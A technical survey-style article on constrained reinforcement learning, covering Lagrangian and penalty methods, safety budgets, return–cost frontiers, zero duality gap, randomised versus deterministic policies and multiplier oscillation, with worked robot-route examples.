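# Lagrangian and penalty methods in constrained reinforcement learning, and the effect of the safety budget

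## Constrained reinforcement learning: rewards, costs and the safety budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost that records unsafe or unwanted events, and a limit on the total cost the agent may incur, called the safety budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models, where the cost represents harmful text, among the promising uses.

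Most training methods enforce the budget by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. The weight is either a Lagrange multiplier, which is adjusted during training, or a penalty coefficient, which the designer fixes or schedules. The same method can produce quite different behaviour under a different budget, and the weight is the first thing to check for an explanation.

### The constrained problem

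A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives a probability to each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward of an episode. J_R(π) is the average return over the episodes that π produces, and J_C(π) is the average total cost. With a safety budget d, the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

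A sequential decision problem with costs and limits of this sort is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is the usual reference.

Many papers also discount, multiplying the reward or cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below one, so that later events count for less. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) discounts both the reward and the cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. This difference matters when comparing budgets across papers, because a cost of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode adds up to 1,000 without discounting and about 100 with γ = 0.99.

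The standard test case is a robot that must reach a goal past a hazard zone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) built a family of such tasks in simulation in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot earns reward for moving towards a target and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside a circular hazard zone on the floor. Episodes last 1,000 steps. They set the budget d to 25, so a policy may spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode in the zones.

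Suppose the robot has only two routes. The direct route crosses the zone and has a return of 10 and a cost of 50. The detour has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. With d = 25, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an average return of 8 and an average cost of exactly 25.

### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

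Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost. The policy maximizes L for a given λ, and the multiplier minimizes L for a given policy. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is under budget, the bracket is negative and L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. A policy's worst case over λ is therefore minus infinity if it exceeds the budget and equal to its return otherwise, so the policy with the best worst case solves the original constrained problem.

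The term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy can be trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the altered reward r − λc. The budget therefore affects the policy only through λ. Two training runs with different budgets but the same λ, policy and data would make the same policy update.

The basic algorithm alternates between the two problems:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
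2. Average the returns and the total costs, to estimate J_R and J_C.
3. Update the policy with any standard algorithm, on r − λc.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size, and go back to the first step.

The last update is gradient descent on λ. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so each step adds a multiple of the excess cost to λ. The max keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for entering the zone.

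In the two-route example, suppose that λ starts at 0, η = 0.001, and the robot always switches fully to whichever route has the higher penalized return. The direct route is 25 over budget, so λ rises by 0.025 each round, to 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and then 0.1. The penalized return is 10 − 50λ for the direct route and 6 for the detour, so the robot switches to the detour once λ passes 0.08. This break-even value is the optimal multiplier λ*, the extra return that one more unit of budget would allow. The detour has zero cost, which is 25 under budget, so λ falls back to 0.075 and the robot returns to the direct route. From then on it alternates, and its cost averages 25 although every round is 25 over or under budget. Neural-network policies change more gradually than this, but similar overshoot is a known weakness of the method.

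PPO-Lagrangian uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, for the third step of this loop. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual of a widely used software library, describes a rescaling step that the formulas leave out. The policy update uses advantages, which estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average action. The library subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, then divides the result by 1 + λ. The weights on reward and cost are then 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to one, so a large λ shifts weight from reward to cost without inflating the size of the policy updates.

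### Stating an allowance and stating a price

An alternative is to train on r − βc with a fixed penalty coefficient β. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is the multiplier loop with η = 0, so the multiplier stays at its starting value. The change to the code is trivial, but the designer now has to know how much reward a unit of cost is worth, rather than how much cost to allow.

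OpenAI's post *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark by Ray and his co-authors, compares fixed penalties with constraints using the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. With a fixed fine, a high enough fare makes reckless driving profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

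With a fixed penalty, the robot always drives through the zone if β is below 0.08 and never does if β is above 0.08. A designer could not work out 0.08 from a description of the task without already knowing the return of each route. Even at exactly 0.08, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the reward does not favour the half-and-half policy that the budget calls for. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove a related general result that, for a class of problems that includes CMDPs, no reward function that stays fixed over time can express the goal.

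Ray and colleagues argue for stating safety as a constraint for four reasons. First, engineers already treat safety as keeping a system away from hazardous circumstances, which is effectively a constraint. Second, with a penalty, there is no way to check before training whether the chosen trade-off will give the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Third, a fixed trade-off ignores safety during training, even if the final policy turns out well. Fourth, safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A constraint can use that point as its threshold, but a weighted sum of reward and cost has no term for it.

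Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits improve accountability, because outsiders can check them and see when they are relaxed. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They report that a search over penalty coefficients needed seven full training runs to train a neural network with half its parameters set to zero, while a constrained method can do so in one. That figure comes from classification, so it is only a rough indication for reinforcement learning.

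The main objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and an error in it produces an unsafe agent that stays within budget. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards, and that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular widget. Their experiments do not test this conjecture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, makes the more modest argument that the problems people want to solve are, more often than not, easiest to specify with several objectives.

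Their claim about safety during training is weaker than the rest. They write that formulating safety as a constraint, and satisfying it throughout exploration, resolves both faults of the penalty. That is true by definition, but the multiplier loop does not ensure that the constraint is satisfied throughout exploration. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Lagrangian method often violates the constraint during training, because the value of λ at a given moment may still permit an unsafe policy. With λ starting at zero, the first rounds have no safety term.

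The designer still has to tune the loop. According to OmniSafe, the method is sensitive to the initial λ and its learning rate. High values may leave the agent with little reward, and low values may let it break the limit. In a classification test by Ramirez and colleagues, however, the Lagrangian approach hit its target across step sizes spanning orders of magnitude, while no penalty coefficient on the same grid of values did. The two accounts probably differ because a classifier can measure its constraint directly on the data, whereas a reinforcement learner has to estimate J_C from a limited number of noisy episodes. Even with a badly chosen η, though, the designer is still aiming at the right limit, which isn't true of a badly chosen β. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit better where no firm limit exists and the cost is one preference among several.

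### Three meanings of "budget"

A sentence about "the effect of the budget" can refer to any of three numbers.

The final limit d is the standard for the finished policy, and the initial training budget d₀ is the limit in force when training starts. The two are equal in a plain run, but under a budget schedule they differ, and the limit moves from d₀ to d over the training epochs. Because the multiplier update compares cost with the limit currently in force, d₀ determines whether early mistakes are penalized. Suppose an untrained robot spends 40 steps per episode in the hazard zone. With d₀ = 50 and λ starting at zero, λ stays at zero and the policy trains on reward alone. With d₀ = 25, λ rises by 15η after the first batch. Both runs can end with the same d, but whether they also end with the same policy has to be tested by experiment.

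The safety budget d is the total cost allowed in an episode. The remaining budget z starts at d and falls by the cost c of each step, so its next value is z − c. Wachi and colleagues give a discounted version, which also divides by γ at each step because later costs count for less. They use it to show that keeping an episode's total cost within the budget is equivalent to never incurring a cost larger than the remaining budget. For example, if each step in the zone costs one unit, a robot with three units left must leave within three steps. An ordinary policy does not observe z and so cannot act on it, which is one reason to give the policy its remaining budget as an input.

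Notation varies between papers, so a symbol alone does not identify the quantity. Chow and colleagues write d₀ for the final limit, while *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses d₀ for the distribution of starting states and β for the limit.

### Limits on averages, on episodes and on training

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits only the average cost. The half-and-half robot satisfies it with d = 25 even though about half its episodes have a cost of 50. This is acceptable for some costs but not for others. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative constraint with an electric car whose energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. A car that met this limit only on average would run out of charge on many trips.

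Stricter limits take several forms. An every-episode limit requires the total cost to stay within d with probability one. A chance constraint lets a stated fraction of episodes go over: *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) asks that the total stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ, so the designer chooses two numbers, the budget and the permitted rate of exceeding it. A tail-risk limit applies to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. For the two-route robot, with a limit of 25 in every case, the differences are large:

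| Limit | Largest share of episodes on the direct route | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 in 2 | 8.0 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 6.4 |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 1 in 20 | 6.2 |
| Every episode | none | 6.0 |

Wachi and colleagues note that formulations requiring safety with probability one usually achieve greater safety but lower reward.

A limit on the average number of unsafe steps can also enforce a probabilistic limit if the designer makes it small enough. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 expected steps guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost function on this principle and shows that discounting weakens the guarantee by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches one. The converse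 does not hold. A robot that enters the unsafe zone in 1% of episodes and stays for 50 steps meets the 5% limit but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, ten times the budget.

Other limits apply to single steps. A car has to obey the speed limit at each moment, and the limit changes along the road. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It adds a run-time filter that sets a cost threshold for each action based on the remaining budget, the remaining steps and the context.

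All of these conditions can describe a finished policy, but a robot learning on a real factory floor can do damage during training. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that aim at safety after convergence from those that also guarantee it during training. Of the algorithms they list that learn by interacting with an environment under an average-cost limit, only DOPE has a guarantee of safety during training. They list no theoretical guarantee for PPO-Lagrangian, either during training or after convergence.

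Safety during training needs its own measure. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) scores a learner on the constraint violation it accumulates over all its training episodes, alongside the reward it forgoes. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. With d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run that kept to the budget on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They count all cost, including cost below the limit, on the grounds that equal costs usually mean equal risk. They acknowledge that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one. They also doubt that algorithms learning only from fresh experience can ever achieve a very low cost rate, since such algorithms must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

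## Mathematical results: how the best policy changes with the budget

For a finite task with a known model, the effect of the budget can be calculated without a learning algorithm. Changing the budget changes one number in a linear programme, and solving that programme gives the best return, the optimal multiplier and the policy.

The example throughout is a robot with four routes to its goal. It chooses one route at the start of each episode, and it may choose at random.

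| Route | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| D | 30 | 9 |
| C | 40 | 10 |

### The linear programme over visit frequencies

Optimising directly over policies is awkward, because the return is not a linear function of the action probabilities. A change in what the robot does in one state also changes how often it reaches the others. Altman's book gets round this by optimising over how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. For a policy π and a discount factor γ, the visit frequency is

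x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. Many papers use the name "occupancy measure" or "occupation measure" for x. Return and cost are both linear in x, so the constrained problem becomes:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d,
- Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′,
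- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in s′. The equation for each state requires visits to s to equal starts in s plus arrivals. Any x that satisfies these conditions corresponds to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). In states with no visits, the action probabilities can be chosen freely.

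The recovered policy looks only at the current state, yet it has the same frequencies as any policy that produced x, including one with a memory. Memory therefore cannot improve the average return under a limit on average cost. (Under a limit on every episode it can, since the cost already spent then affects the best action.)

Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the budget appears only on the right-hand side of this programme. In the four-route task, x reduces to the share of episodes on each route, and the programme maximises 4p_A + 8p_B + 9p_D + 10p_C subject to 10p_B + 30p_D + 40p_C ≤ d, with non-negative shares that sum to one.

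### The best return as a function of the budget

Let V(d) be the highest return that any policy can reach with an average cost of at most d. The graph of V is the return–cost frontier. V never falls as d grows, because every policy that fits a given budget also fits any larger one.

V is also concave, meaning that each further unit of budget adds no more return than the one before. If x₁ and x₂ are the optimal frequencies for budgets d₁ and d₂, their average also satisfies the bookkeeping equations, since these are linear, so some policy has exactly those average frequencies. Its cost is at most halfway between d₁ and d₂, and its return is halfway between V(d₁) and V(d₂). The best policy for the halfway budget must do at least as well. The same argument works for any other weighting.

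In a finite task, V is also made of straight segments. Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate a theorem by Altman that the visit frequencies of any policy are a weighted average of the frequencies of deterministic policies. A finite task has only finitely many deterministic policies. If each is plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, the achievable combinations fill the smallest convex region containing the points. V follows the upper edge of this region up to the highest return, then stays flat.

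For the robot, the edge runs from A to B with slope (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4, and from B to C with slope (10 − 8)/30 = 1/15. D lies below the second segment, which has a height of 9.33 at a cost of 30. Hence:

- V(d) = 4 + 0.4d for d from 0 to 10,
- V(d) = 8 + (d − 10)/15 for d from 10 to 40,
- V(d) = 10 for d above 40.

The slope of V is the optimal multiplier λ*. Because V is concave, a straight line that touches it at d with slope λ* lies on or above it everywhere, so V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d) for every other budget d′. A policy with average cost J_C(π) has a return of at most V(J_C(π)). Putting the two together gives

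J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ V(d) for every policy π.

The left-hand side is the Lagrangian. At the price λ* no policy can score more than V(d), and the constrained optimum scores exactly that.

| Budget | Best policy | V(d) | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A and B, half each | 6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | B always | 8 | any value from 1/15 to 0.4 |
| 25 | B and C, half each | 9 | 1/15 |
| 50 | C always | 10 | 0 |

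Changing the budget may therefore leave the multiplier unchanged or shift it a lot. Budgets of 15 and 35 have the same λ*, although the robot takes route C in a sixth of episodes under one and five sixths under the other. Between budgets of 9 and 11, however, λ* falls by a factor of six. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) use the slope to measure how restrictive a cost limit is, and estimate it for simulated robots.

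Within one segment, the policy changes very little. Another theorem of Altman's implies that, with a single constraint, some optimal policy is deterministic in all but one state, where it mixes two actions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that only the mixing probability has to change as the budget moves over the range of costs this mixture can produce. This is because the linear programme's optimality conditions still hold, with the same multipliers, as long as the policy uses no new action. For the robot, the share of route C is (d − 10)/30 for budgets d between 10 and 40.

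The proviso about new actions matters because a policy close to an optimal one need not be optimal for its own cost. Suppose the robot has been taking B under a budget of 10 and now takes D in 1% of episodes. Its cost rises to 10.2 and its return to 8.010, whereas a mixture of B and C with the same cost has an only slightly higher return of 8.013. Zadorojniy and Shwartz add that the optimal policy does not, in general, vary continuously with the constraint.

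The starting distribution μ is also on the right-hand side, so changing where episodes start can have the same effect as changing the budget. With d = 20 and every episode starting at the fork, the robot should take B two thirds of the time and C one third. If half the episodes start at the goal, at no cost, the others can average a cost of 40, and the robot should always take C. An ordinary decision problem has a policy that is best from every starting point, but a constrained one may not, as Csaba Szepesvári shows with a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

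### What a fixed price selects

Now replace the budget with a fixed price β per unit of cost, so that the robot maximises return minus β times cost.

| Price | A | B | D | C | Selected route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | C |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | −6 | −10 | A |

A multiplier below 1/15 selects policy C, one between 1/15 and 0.4 selects B, and one above 0.4 selects A. As a designer raises the multiplier from zero, the cost stays at 40 until the multiplier passes 1/15, then drops to 10 and stays there until the multiplier passes 0.4, when it drops to 0.

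No Lagrange multiplier makes D the best policy, because the multiplier would have to be at most 0.05 for D to score at least as well as B, and at least 0.1 for D to score at least as well as C. The first bound follows from D having one more unit of return than B and 20 more units of cost.

A search over prices will never find D. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the limit applies to the average cost or to every episode. If it applies to the average, D is a poor choice, because taking B a third of the time and C two thirds of the time has the same average cost of 30 and an average return of 9.33. But two thirds of those episodes cost 40. If the designer wants no episode to cost more than 30, D is the best route available.

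As in the two-route example, the mixtures tie. When the multiplier is exactly 1/15, B and C both score 7.33, and so does every mixture of them, so the score doesn't identify the half-and-half policy that is best at d = 25.

The return of a learner restricted to deterministic policies rises in jumps as the budget grows. With a budget of 9, it must take A, for a return of 4. With a budget of 10, it can take B, which doubles the return to 8. A learner that can mix goes from 7.6 to 8 over the same step. The deterministic learner then gains nothing from a larger budget until the budget reaches 30.

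### Zero duality gap

For any λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. This equals the highest achievable return on the altered reward, plus λd. The value of g(λ) is never less than V(d), because a policy within budget has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes g(λ), and the duality gap is that minimum minus V(d).

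With d = 25, g(λ) is 10 at λ = 0, 9.25 at 0.05, 9 at 1/15, 11 at 0.2 and 16.5 at 0.5. The minimum is 9, which equals V(25), so the gap is zero. The tangent-line argument above shows that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example.

The gap depends on whether the robot may choose routes at random. If it may only use deterministic routes, g stays the same, because for any given multiplier some single route attains the highest score. But the best single route at d = 25 is B, with a return of 8, so the gap is now 1. At d = 9 the gap is 3.6.

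Altman showed in the 1990s, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that the linear programme and its dual have no gap under suitable conditions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the result for modern reinforcement learning, with continuous states and actions and discounted totals. Their theorem's two stated conditions are that the reward and cost signals are bounded and that some policy keeps strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The policies must also range over all probability distributions on actions, not just those that a particular network can represent.

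The result needs a proof because the return is not concave in the policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies, state by state, can produce a policy worse than both. Paternain and colleagues avoid this problem by working with visit frequencies, whose possible values form a convex set. They then use the averaging argument given earlier to show that the best return is a concave function of the limits. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap, by a standard theorem of convex analysis.

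With d = 0, the robot's problem does not satisfy Slater's condition, because no route has a cost below zero. The duality gap is still zero, as it is for any solvable finite linear programme, but every λ of 0.4 or more is now optimal, so the optimal multipliers no longer have an upper bound.

In practice the policy is a neural network with a limited number of parameters. Paternain and colleagues suppose that the network can imitate any policy to within ε, where ε limits the total difference between the two sets of action probabilities in every state. Let B_R and B_C be the largest possible reward and cost of a single step. With one constraint, their bound on the dual optimum D_θ for the network is:

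V(d) ≥ D_θ ≥ V(d) − (B_R + λ_ε B_C) · ε / (1 − γ).

The term with B_R covers return lost through imperfect imitation. This imperfection can also raise the cost by up to B_C ε / (1 − γ), so the proof uses a budget smaller by that amount. λ_ε is the multiplier for this smaller budget, and the second term covers the return given up for the safety margin. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, and rewards and costs are at most 1 per step. The margin is then one unit of discounted cost, and the loss is at most 1 + λ_ε, compared with a largest possible return of 100.

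The bound is weakest for tight budgets, where the frontier is steepest and λ_ε is therefore large. If the reduced budget is below the lowest achievable cost, λ_ε is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory does not match practice. Most networks in the literature output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they are not universal approximators of policies. For example, a robot whose steering angle follows a bell curve cannot go left half the time and right half the time without sometimes driving toward whatever lies between.

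The numerical test uses a grid with two bridges, the shorter of which is unsafe. The agent gets 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each other step, and the constraint requires it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm computed the best policy for each multiplier, the measured gap vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the policy to treat neighbouring cells alike made the gap larger, and with very coarse groupings the agent could not learn a successful policy. These results agree with the theory, but a small grid with a table of action probabilities is about the easiest case to test.

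Uncertainty about the environment can create a duality gap even when the agent may use any policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where a transition probability lies between a lower and an upper bound and the policy must do well in the worst case. The gap in this example is positive, but it becomes zero when the two bounds are equal. The averaging proof requires each policy to have one set of visit frequencies. With several possible models, a policy has several sets, and the model that is worst for return may differ from the one that is worst for cost.

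### Why the optimal multiplier does not give the policy

In finite tasks, training on r − λ*c does not necessarily solve the constrained problem, even when λ* is known. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it does the "scalarization fallacy". Spoor and colleagues, however, write that the unconstrained problem at λ* is, in theory, equivalent to the constrained one.

A zero gap means that the minimum of g(λ) equals V(d), but a policy that attains g(λ*) can still exceed the budget. At d = 25 and λ* = 1/15, always taking C and always taking B are both optimal for the unconstrained problem. Always taking C exceeds the budget by 15, while always taking B stays within it but earns one unit of return less than the best policy within budget. Szepesvári argues more generally that an ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic solution, so a solver working at λ* may return one. If every deterministic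 policy is suboptimal for the constrained problem, the solver's answer is then wrong for that problem.

He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so his strategy gives her no reason to randomise. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Alice needs a strategy that still works after Bob adapts, and the constrained learner likewise needs a policy that leaves the multiplier unchanged. At d = 25, only the half-and-half mixture does this, because route C would raise the multiplier and route B would lower it.

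The difficulty comes from the ties at λ*. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rules out the problem's non-convexity as the cause, because the duality gap is zero despite it.

The shortcut works when there are no ties. At d = 10, every λ strictly between 1/15 and 0.4 makes B the only best policy, and B has a cost of exactly 10. The shortcut also works wherever the frontier curves smoothly, as it may in tasks with continuous actions. The tangent line touches the frontier at a single point there, so every policy that is best at λ* has the right cost. The claim by Spoor and colleagues holds in these cases but fails along the straight segments of the frontier, which in a finite task cover every budget between two corners.

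Knowing λ* more precisely does not help on a straight segment of the frontier. Setting λ to 0.066 selects C and setting it to 0.067 selects B, and no value between them reliably produces an average cost of 25. Paternain and colleagues write that weights and limits trace the same set of best trade-offs. This is true of the frontier as a whole, but a multiplier can select points inside a straight segment only when policies tie. Their convergence theorem for the multiplier loop has a related restriction, because it bounds g at the current multiplier but not the cost of the learner's current policy.

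If the model is known, solving the linear programme gives the frequencies, and the division given earlier turns them into the right policy. A learner that alternates between B and C can keep both and draw one at random before each episode, in the proportions that meet the budget. Szepesvári proposed updating the policy in small gradient steps while the multiplier adjusts quickly, so that the policy can settle on a mixture, but he had not seen a complete proof that this works.

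### How much randomness a budget requires

An optimal policy under constraints may need to choose some actions at random. By Altman's theorem, in the form that Zadorojniy and Shwartz use, some optimal policy for a problem with K constraints needs at most K actions beyond one per state. With one budget, that policy chooses at random in at most one state, however many states there are.

Feinberg and Shwartz extended this to problems with infinitely many states. Their 1996 paper, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, shows that if any policy meets all M constraints, there is an optimal one that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. A policy that randomises in only one state still does so on every visit, possibly infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore also construct optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the randomisation along any single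 run. These policies become deterministic after some step. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* studies how the optimal mixture changes with the limit on cost, and uses this to improve their algorithm for finding such policies.

Another option is to pick a deterministic policy at random before the episode and follow it to the end. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study when a randomised policy can be replaced by this kind of random choice among simpler policies without changing the visit frequencies.

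Two policies with equal visit frequencies have the same average return and cost, but their individual episodes can differ. Take a robot that drives four laps per episode, with a shortcut on each lap that has a cost of 10. If it tosses one coin before the episode to decide whether to take every shortcut or none, half its episodes cost 40 and half cost nothing. If it tosses a new coin on each lap, only one episode in sixteen costs 40. Both policies have an average cost of 20, so any budget on average cost allows both or neither. A designer who wants fewer high-cost episodes should prefer the second policy.

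The same indifference can make the optimal policy undesirable. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that limits on expected cost allow optimal policies that combine rare catastrophes with frequent, overly cautious behaviour. The four-route robot's optimal policy at d = 25 is a mild example, since half its episodes cost 40 and the other half stay 15 under budget. Adding a fifth route with a return of 100 and a cost of 1,000 makes the problem much worse. The optimal policy at d = 25 then takes B in 98.5% of episodes and the new route in 1.5%, for a return of 9.39 instead of 9. Its average cost is still exactly 25, and it no longer uses route C.

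All these results assume that reward and cost share one discount factor. The visit frequencies depend on γ, so the linear programme above does not cover a method that discounts the reward but not the cost. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* finds optimal policies with similarly limited randomisation when there are several discount factors, but the actions that randomisation adds are then counted over the whole run instead of over states.

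### When the policy must be deterministic

Some designers will not accept a randomized policy. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that randomly decides what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability and explanation. He expects similar objections in autonomous driving. Using a pseudorandom generator with a recorded seed would make the choices reproducible, but it would not give people a reason for why they got the worse outcome.

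Ruling out randomness can greatly reduce the return. At d = 9 the robot gets 4 instead of 7.6, and in Szepesvári's two-state example the loss can be as large as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. Ruling out randomness can also make the problem much harder to solve. With randomisation, checking whether any policy meets all the limits is a linear feasibility problem, which can be solved efficiently. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that the same problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

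The proof turns a known hard problem into a constrained decision problem. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits each of its N points exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is a classic hard problem. Szepesvári sets out the translation as follows:

1. Treat each point as a state and each outgoing link as an action.
2. Give a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves a chosen starting point, and nothing otherwise, with γ = 1/2.
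3. Require the discounted total to be at least 1/(1 − γᴺ), and also at most 1/(1 − γᴺ).

A deterministic policy follows a fixed path. If the path first returns to the start after m steps, the total is 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γᵐ). If it never returns, the total is 1. Both limits hold only when m = N. The path cannot repeat a point before it returns to the start, because a deterministic policy would then repeat that loop forever, so it must visit every point exactly once. Any efficient test for a feasible deterministic policy would therefore also detect Hamiltonian cycles. A randomised policy can reach the same total by, for instance, mixing a shorter loop with a path that never returns, so the existence of a feasible randomised policy does not show that there is a Hamiltonian cycle.

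This is a worst-case result, and it uses two constraints. With a single budget, feasibility is easy to check even for deterministic policies, because one can find the policy with the lowest cost, which is an ordinary decision problem, and compare that cost with d. But Szepesvári cites a 1994 result by Filar and Krass that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for one class of problems with long-run average rewards.

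### Constraints and the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In an essay, Szepesvári tests this hypothesis against constrained problems and finds it too narrow. A constrained problem is equivalent to a linear programme, but in general no single reward over the same states and actions has the constrained optimum as its only solution. The result by Zahavy and colleagues on rewards that stay fixed over time supports the same conclusion.

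*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) approaches the hypothesis by examining which conditions on an agent's preferences are necessary and sufficient for an ordinary sum of rewards to represent them. Preferences that ignore the past can be represented by a reward for each transition and a factor that multiplies the future return. This is slightly more general than a plain sum, which requires a further condition. The paper starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under risk. One of these, independence, requires that someone who prefers B to C also prefer B to a coin toss between B and C.

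A budget of 25 breaks this rule. Route B is within budget and C is not, so B ranks above C. But a coin toss between B and C is also within budget, and its return of 9 is higher than B's return of 8, so the coin toss ranks above both. No way of scoring whole episodes can reproduce this order, because the expected score of a coin toss always lies between the scores of its two outcomes.

A defender of the hypothesis can argue that the ranking is mistaken, because if a cost of 40 is unacceptable, it is odd to accept it in half of all episodes for a little more return. This objection is fair when someone bears the cost within one episode, as with an injury. It is much weaker when the average is what matters. For example, if a fleet of vehicles has a cap on total emissions, it makes sense to let some trips exceed the average as long as others stay below it.

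Despite his verdict on the hypothesis, Szepesvári recommends that researchers prioritize understanding single-reward problems, partly because gradient methods built for them can be reused inside a constrained solver that keeps adjusting the weights.

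## Analysis of multiplier updates: overshoot, slow recovery and convergence

The standard update adds η(J_C − d) to λ after every batch. Ignoring the clipping that keeps λ nonnegative, a λ that starts at zero equals η times the total excess cost so far. It therefore depends on the whole history of the policy's cost and only slightly on the latest value. As a result, cost overshoots the budget in both directions, and high cost early in training can keep the penalty high long after the policy has become safe.

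### Why cost oscillates around the budget

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), analysed the update for neural networks in general. A vector x moves downhill on f + λg, where f is the quantity to minimise and g = 0 is the constraint, while λ grows at a rate equal to g. Combining the two equations of motion gives

x″ + A x′ + g∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

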